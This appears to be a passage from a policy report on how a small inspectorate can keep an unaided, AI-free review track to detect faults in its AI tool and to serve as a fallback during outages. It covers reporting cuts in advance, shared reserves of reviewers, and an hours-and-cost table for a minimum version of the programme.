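The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Control (QC) Reviews* (2023) bars states from challenging their food stamp error rates on the basis of the sample size they chose. The inspectorate could adopt a similar principle by always publishing the highest error rate that its sample cannot rule out. If reviewers found no missed breaches, cutting the sample from 300 cleared cases to 100 would raise that figure from 1% to 3%, so the cut would immediately make the director's own office look worse.

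Requiring an oversight body to report cuts in advance gives outsiders time to object, but the requirement can become a formality, as the official certification before the Loran-C shutdown seems to have been. Reports after the fact may come too late. Social Security's report on its fiscal 2024 reviews reflects a law passed in July 2025, so Congress received it at least nine months after the year ended.

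The duty must also cover losses that nobody formally decides on. The FDA's milk tests stopped because too few people were left to run them, and many state regulators first learned of it from the press. The inspectorate's rule could require a public notice 60 days before any planned cut, and within a week of the number of qualified unaided reviewers falling below a set level. The notice should state what the smaller track could no longer detect. For example, cutting the hold-out from 320 cases to 150 would reduce the chance of revealing the bad update within a year from about two in three to just over one in three.

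Combining the track with training or quality control makes the same hours serve several purposes. This is probably the best protection for a small office, since reviewers need the practice anyway. But the other purpose can take over, as the search for unpaid tax has in most of the IRS's research audits. To avoid this, the director should draw the cases at random first and then use them for training, even if some teach little. Training also needs protection. In Tuckett's survey, 44% of asylum decision makers said they had received no mentoring, and many told inspectors that their targets left no time for the five training days they were due each year.

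Agencies can share a reserve of unaided reviewers to reduce the cost, but they may all need it at once. If four inspectorates shared 25 reservists and lost the same AI supplier, each would get about six people, who could close roughly 80 cases a month. Each agency would also be tempted to let the others do the training. A shared service can fail everywhere at once, as the milk tests did, but the milk code also lets laboratories split a sample between them and compare results. Inspectorates could likewise exchange a few old files each year so they could still test one another if the shared programme closed.

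### A minimum version for a small office

The full programme for the inspectorate would take about 5,740 hours a year, or 3.6 of its 50 posts. This covers the 320 unaided cases, 40 second reviews with AI, 100 planted cases, controls to keep AI out, yearly tests and unaided training for recruits. Few small bodies could staff an equivalent programme.

A cheaper version of the track would be sized for the inspectorate's 2,000 most urgent cases. Reviewing them without AI takes 20,000 hours a year, the full-time work of 12.5 reviewers. The director could keep 20 people qualified to do this, which allows for absences and failed tests, and let the other 30 work only with AI. The 20 would share 150 randomly chosen unaided cases a year, seven or eight each, scheduled so that nobody goes more than four months without one.

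The table shows how many more hours this would take than doing the same cases with AI. The small office is a tenth of the inspectorate's size, with five reviewers, 2,000 cases a year and two people qualified to work unaided.

| Yearly task | Inspectorate | Small office |
|---|---|---|
| Random unaided cases (150 or 15) | 900 hours | 90 hours |
| Preparing files without AI material, sealing findings and declaring tools used | 100 hours | 10 hours |
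| Test for each qualified reviewer | 133 hours | 13 hours |
| Two-day outage drill, using some of the random cases and a few urgent ones | 72 hours | 7 hours |
| Unaided training for new members of the qualified group | 660 hours | 66 hours |
| Half an hour a week checking the backup files | 26 hours | 26 hours |
| Total | 1,891 hours | 212 hours |
| Share of all reviewers' time | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The training figure assumes that a tenth of the qualified group leaves each year and that each replacement takes 330 extra hours. The small office would train someone about once every five years, so its costs would vary from year to year. Neither total includes equipment or the time to write the tests.

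The cheaper version provides a usable fallback for urgent work but a weak benchmark. The inspectorate would need three years of results to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one after the bad update, and the gap would have to last that long. The small office can learn almost nothing about its AI from fifteen cases a year. It could pool its results with nine similar offices, provided they all use the same tool, standard and way of drawing cases. They could also share the work of writing test tasks.

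If the director has to cut further, she should reduce the number of random cases before she cuts the training of replacements. With 60 cases a year, each of the 20 reviewers would still do one every four months, and the office would save another 600 hours. She could restore the larger sample within weeks once funding returned. Ending the training instead would save only slightly more, and the skill would be much harder to restore.
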